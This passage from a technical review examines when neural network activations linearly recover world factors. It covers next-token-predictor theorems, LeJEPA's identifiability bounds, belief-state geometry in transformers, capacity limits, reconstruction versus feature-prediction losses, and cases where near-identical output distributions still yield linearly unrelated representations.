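Text fits these theorems less well. A paragraph rarely reveals every fact about how it came to be written, so an encoder usually can't recover all the factors from it. At most, a network can represent how probable each possibility is. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about such representations. Its factors are discrete concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, which can cause one another in any pattern. The text x and the next token y both depend on c and are independent of each other given c.

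Under these assumptions, and some conditions described below, the activations of a perfect next-token predictor are approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c1|x), log p(c2|x), …] + b,

where c1, c2 and so on run through every combination of concept values. The activations are thus a linear map of the log of the posterior. The derivation begins with Bayes' rule, which holds for every c:

log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y).

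We average both sides over c with weights p(c|y) and subtract the same equation for a comparison token y0. The left side is then (g(y) − g(y0))·f(x), by the softmax formula. The right side is a weighted sum of the log posteriors, plus a constant and an error from the last term. We get the result by doing this for M tokens and inverting the matrix of output vectors, as Roeder and colleagues do.

On this account, a probe measures how strongly the text supports a concept, which can differ from whether the concept is true, because a misleading text would move the activations just as an accurate one would. For a yes-or-no concept, the natural quantity to probe is the log odds, which are 0 when the probability is 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99.

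One weak point of the theorem is its assumption that the next token depends on the text only through the concepts c. To complete a half-written word, a model needs the letters so far, so c has to include a lot of detail that nobody would call a human concept.

A small error also requires that the text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about c, and that the comparison tokens have nearly the same implications for the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend the second condition by arguing that each concept can give rise to many different tokens. But the entries of A come from the differences between the comparison tokens' implications, so the signal shrinks along with the error, and the theorem doesn't bound the error relative to the signal. The later *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) requires the text to leave no uncertainty about c for exact recovery.

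A also usually has no inverse. Just 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, while a model has only thousands of activations. To read one concept by itself, Liu and colleagues consider pairs of texts that differ only in that concept and leave little doubt about its value.

Their main test on real models uses 27 such pairs. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two activation vectors, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier lined up with the difference for its own concept and much less with the others. This agrees with the theorem but isn't strong evidence for it, because they trained the classifiers on the same pairs that supplied the differences, and a classifier that separates two groups tends to point from one to the other in almost any representation. Their simulations are more informative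 because they knew the concepts in advance. Linear classification improved as they added observed variables, which left less doubt about the concepts.

### Matching two views of the same scene

A network can also learn without labels or tokens, by comparing related observations such as nearby frames of a video. LeJEPA, a method that Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, trains a network to give two related observations similar activations. A second term in the loss pushes the overall distribution of activations towards a standard normal, to stop the network from giving every input the same activations.

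Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a world with N independent standard normal factors. The factors behind the second view are

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The network minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) having a standard normal distribution. The theorem is that this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

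The proof splits each activation into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Each activation has a total variance of 1, so any variance in the nonlinear parts lowers the correlation between views and raises the loss.

The twisted Gaussian makes a good test, because reconstruction error and the distribution of the code couldn't detect it at all. Its activations contain only odd powers. The part of degree 2n + 1 holds a share (n + 1)·qⁿ/(1 + k²)² of the variance, where q = k²/(1 + k²). Multiplying each share by ρ^(2n+1) and adding them up gives the correlation between views:

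ρ / (1 + k²(1 − ρ²))².

With two factors, the loss is 4 minus four times this correlation. For ρ = 0.9:

| k | Linear R² | Reconstruction error | Correlation between views | LeJEPA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.29 | 2.84 |

So the second view provides information that a single view lacks. Klindt and colleagues used a similar spiral as one of their test mixing functions, and LeJEPA recovered the factors up to a rotation. In larger tests, linear R² stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 factors. But they gave the encoder an architecture that matched the inverse of the mixing function, which isn't possible in real applications. *DSReg* (2026) also notes that a rotation still leaves the individual factors mixed.

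Klindt and colleagues also bound the error when training is imperfect. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum (adjusted for the variance of the activations), and let ε measure how far the activations' covariance matrix is from the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

For the twist with k = 0.1, ε is 0 and δ is about 0.014, so the bound is 0.08. The actual error is 0.04, out of a total variance of 2. The bound is much weaker when the views are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, the same δ would give about 1.2.

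This is the clearest case in which a lower loss implies better linear recovery, and the experiments broadly support it. Across the trained networks, the loss for matching views predicted linear R² best, and Klindt and colleagues call the training loss a reliable proxy for recovery. However, their plots of this relationship include only runs with an R² above 0.9, and selecting those runs requires knowing the true factors. The bound holds without this selection, but it requires normally distributed factors and a known ρ.

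A second theorem covers worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution for both views. In these worlds, every minimiser with uncorrelated, unit-variance activations is linear if and only if the factors are Gaussian. (Linear ICA, by contrast, fails when the factors are Gaussian.) Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given. Other methods can apply the Gaussian assumption to something other than the factors. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) has a theorem in which the prediction errors are Gaussian but the factors can have any overall distribution.

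Klindt and colleagues showed what can happen outside the theory by training networks on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. Linear R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution. They then used pairs of frames from episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm.

| Frames between views | R² for activations, given the angles | R² for first angle, given the activations | R² for second angle, given the activations |
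|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative R² means the linear fit did worse than guessing the average. Klindt and colleagues emphasise the first column, where scores never exceed 0.50. The other two columns correspond to an ordinary linear probe, which still recovered both angles fairly well at a gap of 8 frames but missed the second angle completely with adjacent frames. The controller's data break several assumptions at once, since the angles aren't normally distributed, one joint changes faster than the other, and angles wrap around. The experiment can't separate their effects. But an agent pursuing a goal will usually visit some states far more often than others, so its data may often violate the theorem's assumptions.

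On ImageNet photographs, networks trained with LeJEPA averaged 67.7% on nine yes-or-no labels, compared with 58.9% for DINO, an older method, and 55.5% for raw pixels. Chance is 50%, so most of these factors remain hard to read linearly even with LeJEPA.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which came before most of these theorems, found probabilities represented linearly in the activations of small transformers. The experiment used data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities with every token. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

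A belief state can contain more information than the prediction of the next token. One example is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. After seeing "01", an observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", either the 0 was the random bit and a 0 must follow, or the 1 was the random bit and a 1 must follow. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ and lead to different predictions for later tokens.

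For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues computed the ideal belief for every input and fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64 final activations to the three probabilities that make up this belief. The ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression reproduced it closely. The fit improved during training, and transformers with lower prediction loss had lower regression error. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

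Their other process emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented all the belief states linearly, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95% of the variance in distances between the represented ones, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%.

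The softmax theorem doesn't explain this second result, because it covers only the last layer and only what affects the next token. A perfect loss doesn't guarantee a linear representation either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, built by Rick Goldstein with hand-set weights, that predicts the same process perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. The linear geometry in the second result comes from how gradient descent trains transformers.

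The hidden states also depend partly on which description we choose, since infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to track beliefs over the states of a minimal model.

This work finds activations linear in the probabilities, which is in some tension with Liu and colleagues, who derive activations linear in the logarithms of the probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, log odds are almost linear in the probability, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart. But from 0.9 to 0.99, the log odds more than double while the probability rises by only 0.09. A probe that uses the wrong scale would do worst where the model is most confident.

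*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests a more realistic version. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, switching at random between neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text had to infer the current direction from slight changes in wording. A linear probe predicted the beliefs of an ideal observer, who knew the writing model's probabilities, with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess of the direction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. When a transformer was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the R² on the same test documents was 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the eight styles, and a smaller part from knowing how they follow one another.

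### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

The results for classifiers apply to the world's factors because they assume that the log odds of the labels are linear in those factors. This is a strong assumption, because it depends on how the world is described. In the electrical circuit, a researcher could list R³ as a factor in place of the resistance R without changing the data, but if the log odds are linear in R, they aren't linear in R³. The algebra finds the coordinates in which the log odds are linear, and the results assume that these are the true factors. LeJEPA's assumption that the factors are normally distributed has the same role, since R and R³ can't both be normal. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone can't show whether the world's factors are normal, but they argue that many important factors are sums of many small influences, which tend to be roughly normal.

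The theorems about exact recovery also assume a perfect optimum. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the theorems above, write that current identifiability theory "cannot explain SSL's empirical success". SSL, or self-supervised learning, trains networks on unlabelled data. Nearly all of the theory assumes unlimited data and fully converged training, and it does not account for how initialisation affects the outcome. It also does not readily explain why practitioners often get better results by discarding a network's last few layers. Reizinger and colleagues add that training often stalls very close to the optimum, where models with slightly different losses can differ qualitatively.

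## The view that lower loss can move a model away from the factors

For LeJEPA with normally distributed factors, a lower loss tightens the bound on how far the activations can be from a linear function of the factors. In other settings, a network with a lower loss can be harder to read with a linear probe than one with a higher loss. This can happen when a network has too few activations to represent everything that affects its output, when the evidence makes separate factors dependent on each other, or when representing whatever varies most in the data lowers the loss most. None of these is a failure of training. It is less clear how much they reduce linear readability, because the experiments often measured something else.

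### Too few activations for the factors

Zhou and Klindt proved that a perfect classifier's activations are linear in the factors when the number of activations, m, is at least n′. They define n′, which they call the effective dimensionality, as the rank of W\*, the matrix that turns the factors into the true log odds of the labels. This rank is the number of separate combinations of factors that affect the labels. When m is below n′, no network can match the true probabilities, and Zhou and Klindt showed in a second theorem that the best encoder is "generically nonlinear". To prove this, they assumed that some linear encoder h = Az is optimal and derived a contradiction.

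1. Since m is below n′, some changes to the factors alter the true label probabilities but leave Az unchanged.
2. A continuous encoder can change its activations in one small region and leave the rest alone. At an optimum, no such change can lower the loss anywhere.
3. At the points that A maps to zero, the network gives every label the same probability, while the true probabilities vary from point to point. Step 2 then requires the average output vector, weighted by the true probabilities, to be the same at all these points.
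4. If every label responds differently to the changes that A discards, this is possible only when all the output vectors are equal.
5. A network with equal output vectors gives every label the same probability for every input. Even a very small linear encoder with a suitable output layer does better, so the original encoder wasn't optimal.

A small example shows how the best encoder bends. Let the labels be the four pairs (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1, and let the true probability of a label be proportional to exp(a·z1 + b·z2). Both factors affect the labels, so n′ = 2. Suppose the network has a single activation h, and the output layer multiplies it by a + b to get the score for label (a, b). With that output layer, the lowest loss at each z comes from

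tanh h = (tanh z1 + tanh z2)/2.

When both factors are 3, h is also 3. When one factor is 3 and the other is 0, h is only 0.55. A linear encoder that gave the right value in the first case would give 1.5 in the second. The label probabilities level off as a factor grows, and the best activation levels off with them.

Now suppose each factor is independently −3, 0 or 3 with equal probability. The theorem assumes continuous factors, but using three values keeps the sums short. Averaging over the nine cases gives the first two rows of the table. In the third row, the output layer multiplies h by a alone.

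| Encoder | Average KL divergence | R² for z1 | R² for z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best multiple of z1 + z2 | 0.515 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best nonlinear function | 0.486 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| z1 alone | 0.451 | 1 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the loss falls and both factors become harder to read, as the strong claim predicts. But the third row has a lower loss than both, with a linear encoder that keeps z1 intact and drops z2. The word "generically" in the theorem allows for this exception. Labels that share the same b respond identically to z2, so step 4 of the proof fails. Zhou and Klindt's summary, that the encoder "must distort the geometry", is too strong for cases like this one. When factors affect separate parts of the output, a network with too few activations may leave out one factor instead of distorting the others.

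If the factors are uncorrelated, their R² values add up to at most m, whatever the encoder. Once the activations are rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared correlations of each activation with all the factors add up to at most 1, so the total for m activations is at most m. The sum for an activation reaches 1 only if that activation is a linear function of the factors. In the table, the totals are 1, 0.87 and 1.

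Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with 64 classes and eight factors, all of which affected the labels. They gave the factors directly to two kinds of encoder, one linear and one with three hidden layers of 128 units, and varied m from 2 to 10. They repeated this for three distributions of the factors, with ten random seeds each. Below m = 8, the nonlinear encoder reached a lower KL divergence than the linear one in every setting, and the gap closed as m approached 8. At m = 8 and m = 10, the KL divergence was close to zero for both encoders.

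This confirms that nonlinear encoders do better when activations are scarce, but the experiment measured KL divergence and cross-entropy, not R², so the loss of linear recovery is an inference. The limit above supports the direction of that inference. With m = 6, a linear encoder that uses all its activations has a total R² of 6 out of 8, and a nonlinear encoder must have less. The shortfall could be anything from negligible to severe, and the KL divergence can't be used to determine its size. At m = 2, most of the failure to recover the factors linearly would come from having too few activations, since even the best linear encoder has an average R² of only 0.25.

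It is unclear whether large language models are below the threshold, and Zhou and Klindt don't estimate n′ for any of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, n′ could be as high as 49,999, while the last layer has only thousands of activations, so there may be too few. But rank counts every combination of factors equally, however little it affects the next-token probabilities. If a few thousand combinations account for nearly all the variation in those probabilities, ignoring the rest raises the loss only slightly, and bending the encoder would not lower it much.

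A model can have fewer activations than the world has facts without falling below the threshold, because the threshold depends on how many combinations of those facts affect the next token. In another experiment, Zhou and Klindt used 16 factors, with at most three active at once, and made the labels depend on only eight combinations of them. A linear encoder with eight activations learned those combinations. Ordinary linear regression on the activations reached an R² of about 0.5, which is 8/16, whereas sparse regression, which favors explanations with few active factors, recovered all 16 almost perfectly. Without access to the true factors, a dictionary-learning method reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and less when more were active.

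A linear probe can therefore perform poorly even when the encoder is perfectly linear. In that experiment, the encoder mapped many factors linearly onto a few activations, and a method that exploits sparsity could recover the factors. A nonlinear encoding is harder to reverse, because the researcher would need to know the form of the nonlinear function.

### Factors that the evidence ties together

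Uncertainty increases the number of dimensions a model could use. Storing one probability for each of 20 yes-or-no facts takes 20 numbers, but this loses information unless the facts are independent given the evidence. Storing a probability for every combination of the facts takes 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, which is more than a million.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form small transformers learn. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, each emitting one symbol per step. Three were hidden Markov models with three states and three symbols. The other two had four symbols and a hidden state like that of a simple quantum system. The transformer received each step's five symbols as a single token, one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432, and nothing in the data marked which part of a token came from which process.

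An observer's belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so five separate beliefs take 10 dimensions. A joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. When the processes were independent, the transformers learned to represent the beliefs separately. Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 afterwards, whereas a joint representation would need 135. Each process had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others, with most of its variation in two dimensions. Even the token embeddings, which come before any other computation, had about 12 substantial dimensions that sorted the tokens by their hidden symbols.

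The same thing happened when each process influenced the ones after it, as long as seeing the token left the beliefs independent. It also happened in a transformer with 480 activations, which had ample room for the joint form. Simple recurrent networks had a similar but weaker tendency, and one with 64 activations used about 16 dimensions.

Shai and colleagues then broke the independence by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. To see why this makes beliefs about the processes dependent on each other, take two processes, each equally likely to be up or down, and a token that reports both states. If ε is 0.2 and the token reports "both up", the correct beliefs are as follows.

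| Process 1 | Process 2 | Correct joint belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| up | down | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| down | up | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| down | down | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each process is up with probability 0.9. But if process 1 is down, the token must have been random, and the chance that process 2 is up drops to 0.5. A network that keeps two separate probabilities can't represent this link. It puts the probability that both are down at 0.01 instead of 0.05, which makes its later predictions less accurate.

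The experiments used eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5. At every level, the transformers settled into the 10-dimensional form within hundreds of training steps and used more dimensions only later, as training reduced the loss further. Up to ε = 0.05, the result differed only slightly from the noiseless one. At ε = 0.2, the activations still ended up close to the dimensionality of the separate form, although that form was no longer lossless. With more noise they spread over more dimensions, but even at ε = 0.5 they looked more like the separate form than the joint one.

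A researcher who compared an early checkpoint with a late one in the noisiest runs would therefore find more clearly separated subspaces in the early one, even though it predicts worse. This is good evidence that lower loss can break up separate subspaces, but a linear probe may do just as well on the late checkpoint. In the table, the probability that process 1 is up is the sum of the first two rows, 0.85 + 0.05, and a sum is a linear function. Shai and colleagues give the general version, a fixed linear map that turns any joint belief into the separate ones. If the activations are linear in the joint belief, a probe can still recover each separate belief with an R² of 1.

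That reassurance depends on the network's scale. Liu and colleagues derived activations that are linear in the logarithms of joint probabilities, and the log of 0.85 + 0.05 isn't a weighted sum of the two logs. When the processes are independent, the log odds of process 1 are the same whatever process 2 does, so subtracting one log probability from another gives them. In the table, the log odds of process 1 are 2.8 if process 2 is up and 0 if it is down, while the correct figure for process 1 alone is 2.2. On a log scale, then, dependence between factors could remove their linear readability as well as their separation. The noise experiments counted dimensions, so they can't show whether linear readability was lost.

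A joint belief makes edits harder on either scale. If the two beliefs have separate subspaces, a researcher can change the belief about process 1 without changing the belief about process 2. To lower the probability that process 1 is up in a joint belief, the researcher must decide which combinations of states become more likely, and each choice implies something different about process 2.

In one sense, the later checkpoints are also more accurate. The five processes are separate, but the correct beliefs about them aren't independent once some tokens are random. The early checkpoints are easier to read partly because they wrongly represent these beliefs as independent. Someone who wants to know what beliefs a model represents would be mistaken to prefer an early checkpoint just because it is tidier.

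Shai and colleagues expect frontier models to face "extreme pressure" to keep beliefs separate, since no realistic number of activations could hold a joint belief about very many facts. This seems right, but it also means such models probably can't represent all the links between facts that would help them predict. They would then have fewer activations than the ideal predictor needs, as in the case Zhou and Klindt analyse, and the theorems about perfect predictors wouldn't describe the compromise they learn.

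### Capacity spent on variance

A reconstruction loss depends on how much each factor changes the data, as well as on the number of factors. Suppose each observation consists of two independent numbers, a signal with variance 1 and a nuisance with variance 10, and a linear autoencoder can keep only one number. If it keeps the nuisance, it reconstructs the nuisance exactly but can only output the average for the signal, so its error is 1. If it keeps the signal, its error is 10. The trained autoencoder therefore keeps the nuisance, and a linear probe for the signal has an R² of 0.

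The autoencoder could also keep a weighted sum of the two. If the R² for the signal is r, the R² for the nuisance is 1 − r, and the reconstruction error is

(1 − r)·1 + r·10 = 1 + 9r.

Every gain in the readability of the signal makes the reconstruction worse. This is the strong claim in its purest form, but it is also fragile. With room for a second number, the autoencoder reaches zero error and the signal has an R² of 1. A change of units is enough too. If the sensor recorded the nuisance at a tenth of the scale, its variance would be 0.1, and the best one-number code would be the signal. (A sparse autoencoder that rebuilds a model's activations under a squared error faces the same kind of choice.)

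The linear autoencoder in this example performs principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, used PCA to argue that photographs pose the same problem. They trained a classifier on small photographs from TinyImageNet, keeping only some of the directions in each image. Test accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with an overlapping set of bottom directions, which held only 20%. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was much weaker for images without backgrounds, and it grew with finer classes and more realistic scenes.

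They also trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes. One autoencoder in each pair was trained only to reconstruct the images, while the other was also trained to classify them from its code. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

These results were influential in the case against reconstruction, but they don't show that lower loss means worse features. In the paired autoencoders, the loss didn't indicate which code was better. Within a single run, training for longer, to a lower error, eventually added the useful features, because the autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the more useful ones last. Object class is also a label that people chose, and it may not correspond to a factor behind the image.

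Balestriero and LeCun conclude that an autoencoder with a large enough code can satisfy the goals of both reconstruction and classification. In their linear analysis of TinyImageNet, however, the agreement between the two rose only in proportion to the size of the code, and it became complete only when the code was as large as the image. An autoencoder that heavily compresses realistic photographs may therefore still drop what a researcher wants to find.

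Changing the task can help without enlarging the code. A masked autoencoder, for instance, can't succeed by copying its input. In the linear analysis, masking can bring reconstruction closer to classification, though the best mask size depends on the dataset and some masks make things worse. Adding Gaussian noise to the image, an older technique, makes no difference in the same analysis.

### Predicting features instead of inputs

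A more radical remedy is to remove the decoder. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as LeJEPA, predict the activations for one view of a scene from those for another. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the pixels, its activations needn't encode a large but irrelevant background.

To see how this changes the outcome for the signal and nuisance, suppose the two views are successive moments and the network keeps one number with variance 1. The loss is the average squared difference between the number's values at the two moments, which equals 2 minus twice their correlation. If the signal's correlation over time is 0.9 and the nuisance's is 0.5, a code in which the signal has R² = r has a correlation of 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r). The last column of the table uses 0.5 for the signal and 0.9 for the nuisance.

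| R² for the signal | Reconstruction error | Matching loss, signal lasts longer | Matching loss, nuisance lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Predicting features favors persistence instead of variance. A lower matching loss therefore means a more readable signal if the signal is more persistent than the nuisance, whatever their variances, but it again means a less readable signal if the nuisance is more persistent, as a static background often is. Favoring persistence is often an improvement, because many things people care about, such as the identity and position of objects, change slowly, but it does not reliably prevent the third mechanism.

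*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) reports a fuller version of this comparison. The signal was four numbers that rotated steadily with a little noise, and the distractor was four numbers that drifted at random. Twenty sensors each recorded a different mixture of all eight. Each method compressed the sensor readings to four numbers, and a linear probe was trained to predict the signal from them. As the distractor grew stronger, the R² of a variational autoencoder fell to about zero, while that of a JEPA stayed high.

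The autoencoder failed so completely that Potapov and colleagues doubted the comparison settled the matter in favour of JEPAs, and they looked for other explanations. Only the JEPA had been trained to predict the next moment. When they added next-step prediction to the autoencoder's training, its R² rose to between 0.1 and 0.2. Four random weighted sums of the sensors did better than either version of the autoencoder, which suggests that the reconstruction loss had selected for the wrong directions.

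With a strong distractor, the first four PCA components captured the distractor, and components five to eight held the signal. A probe on components five to eight beat the JEPA. A code of four numbers had missed the signal because it was too short to include those components.

They then built an autoencoder with a longer code, all of which it used for reconstruction, and a gate that learned to select the four most predictable components. It matched or beat the JEPA at nearly every noise level, but had some trouble when the distractor was absent, because a component that is always zero is perfectly predictable. The test is small and linear, but it separates two cases that people in the dispute tend to conflate. A reconstruction loss does much more harm when it decides which few numbers the code keeps than when the code has room for everything and another criterion picks out the signal afterwards.

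The opposing argument is that without a decoder, nothing ties a network's activations to particular variables in the world. LeJEPA recovers normally distributed factors only up to a rotation, which no test on their distribution can detect. *DSReg* instead uses the set of observed variables that each factor affects. Suppose one factor changes an object's position and another changes its colour, and the two affect different sets of observed variables. After a 45° rotation, each activation mixes position and colour and so affects both sets. *DSReg* therefore searches for the rotation in which the activations affect the fewest observed variables in total.

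The accompanying theorem shows that this search recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if LeJEPA has already found them up to a rotation. The result also requires that no two factors affect exactly the same observed variables and that no effects happen to cancel exactly. In practice, *DSReg* estimates the effects by fitting small linear regressions from the activations to the observations around many points in the data. On networks trained on simulated images, it matched the factors one-to-one as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels did. Linear R² didn't change, because a rotation preserves all the information in the activations.

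Thus even separating individual factors doesn't require training a decoder, at least when the conditions hold. But the small regressions do predict observations from activations, as a decoder does. The method still relies on how the input depends on each factor, although it doesn't train the network to reconstruct that input.

Some evidence suggests that contrastive training works better than reconstruction for factors that cause one another. In *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*, Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara (2026) simulated five factors that influence one another both instantly and after a delay. The random disturbances to the factors followed a bell curve whose parameters differed across 256 environments. Their method, iCReN, doesn't need a decoder. It trains a network to identify the environment from recent history and the network's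 estimate of the latest disturbance.

| Method | MCC, separate environments | MCC, continuous change |
|---|---|---|
| iCReN | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| G-CaRL (no VAE) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| IDOL (VAE) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| β-VAE | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| LEAP (VAE) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| iVAE | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The methods based on VAEs did far worse, but this doesn't show that reconstruction was the cause. The simulation satisfied iCReN's assumptions but violated those of some other methods. LEAP, for example, assumes that factors don't influence one another within a time step. β-VAE also had no information about the environments. A fair test would be to add a decoder to iCReN and see whether the MCC falls.

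Yamada and colleagues did add a reconstruction loss to iCReN for recordings of people walking and for weather data. With this loss, iCReN had the lowest error of the methods compared in forecasting people's movements, and the lowest in five of eight regions in forecasting humidity. The true factors are unknown for both datasets, so these results show only that reconstruction was compatible with activations useful for forecasting.

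Reconstruction also has an advantage that these comparisons don't measure. A code that rebuilds the input exactly keeps every factor that can be determined from the input, even if it scrambles them. A JEPA can lose a factor that changes too quickly to help match the two views, and its loss won't show it. A researcher who can't say in advance which factors matter, as is usual with a language model, has reason to worry about both scrambled and lost factors.

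## Whether a nearly optimal loss is enough

The linear theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires two softmax predictors to assign identical probabilities. Trained networks never do, so the theorem matters in practice only if nearly identical probabilities imply nearly linearly related activations. A small KL divergence between the probabilities does not guarantee this.

*Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) reported models with similar, near-optimal losses but highly dissimilar activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that, for any KL divergence above zero, there are two softmax predictors at least that close whose activations no linear map can match. The proof requires at least two activations and more labels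 than activations.

### Swapping the output vectors

The construction has four steps.

1. Take a network whose output vectors all have the same length ρ. Each input's activations point closer to the output vector of its own label than to any other.
2. Make a second network by exchanging the output vectors of some labels.
3. Move the activations of inputs with those labels too, so that each input keeps its angle to its own label's output vector.
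4. Lengthen the output vectors in both networks and leave the activations alone.

A label's logit is the length of the activation vector, times ρ, times the cosine of the angle between the activation vector and the label's vector. The correct label has the largest cosine, so the gap between its logit and the others grows in proportion to ρ, and the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink exponentially. The two networks' log probabilities for the wrong labels still differ, and the difference can grow with ρ. But KL divergence weights each difference by the label's probability, which for wrong labels shrinks much faster than the difference grows. The KL divergence therefore goes to zero as ρ grows, even though the activations don't change.

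The two coins from the start of the report are a small two-dimensional example. The label (a, b) gives the state of both coins, so each input has one correct label out of four.

- Network 1 has activations (z1, z2) and output vectors s·(a, b).
- Network 2 has activations (z1, z1·z2) and output vectors s·(a, a·b).

Network 2 is Network 1 with two output vectors exchanged, those for (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the activations moved to match. Both networks give the correct label a logit of 2s. Of the three wrong labels, two get 0 and one gets −2s. In Network 1 the −2s goes to the label with both coins wrong, and in Network 2 to the label with only the first coin wrong. Working through the softmax gives

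- loss of either network = 2·log(1 + e^(−2s))
- KL divergence between them = 2s·(1 − e^(−2s)) / (e^(2s) + 2 + e^(−2s))

| s | Loss of either network | KL divergence | R² for z2, Network 1 | R² for z2, Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.069 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00067 | 0.0027 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.000012 | 0.000074 | 1 | 0 |

The two losses are equal at every s because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. But the linear theorem requires agreement on all the labels, including the ones that never occur.

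Nielsen and colleagues measure linear similarity with the mean canonical correlation (mCCA). It pairs weighted sums of the two networks' activations so that they correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. A value of 1 means each network's activations are a linear function of the other's. For the coins it is 0.5, because one direction matches perfectly and the other not at all. In their simulation, which exchanged more labels than the coin example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, while the mCCA never exceeded 0.001.

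A corollary applies this to training. If each distinct input has only one label, two networks can both have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero without being linearly related. Text doesn't fit this condition well, because many contexts allow several next tokens, so a network that grew ever more confident would increase its loss. But most tokens are implausible in any given context, and the loss barely depends on how a network ranks those tokens.

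Trained networks may not be able to look exactly like this. The coins have four separate states, so moving two of them creates no discontinuity. If inputs vary continuously from one class to the next, moving one class and not its neighbour makes the representation discontinuous at the border. Nielsen and colleagues note that one of the two encoders in their construction must be discontinuous if both keep all inputs distinct. An image classifier is a continuous function of the pixels, so it could only approximate such a swap, by stretching the region between the classes. This constraint is weaker for language models, since their inputs are discrete tokens.

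### What happens in trained networks

To look for such swaps, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two activations before the output layer. The images of each class formed a cluster. The truck cluster was consistently next to the automobile cluster, but its other neighbour was ships in one training run and horses in another. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mCCA between them was 0.55.

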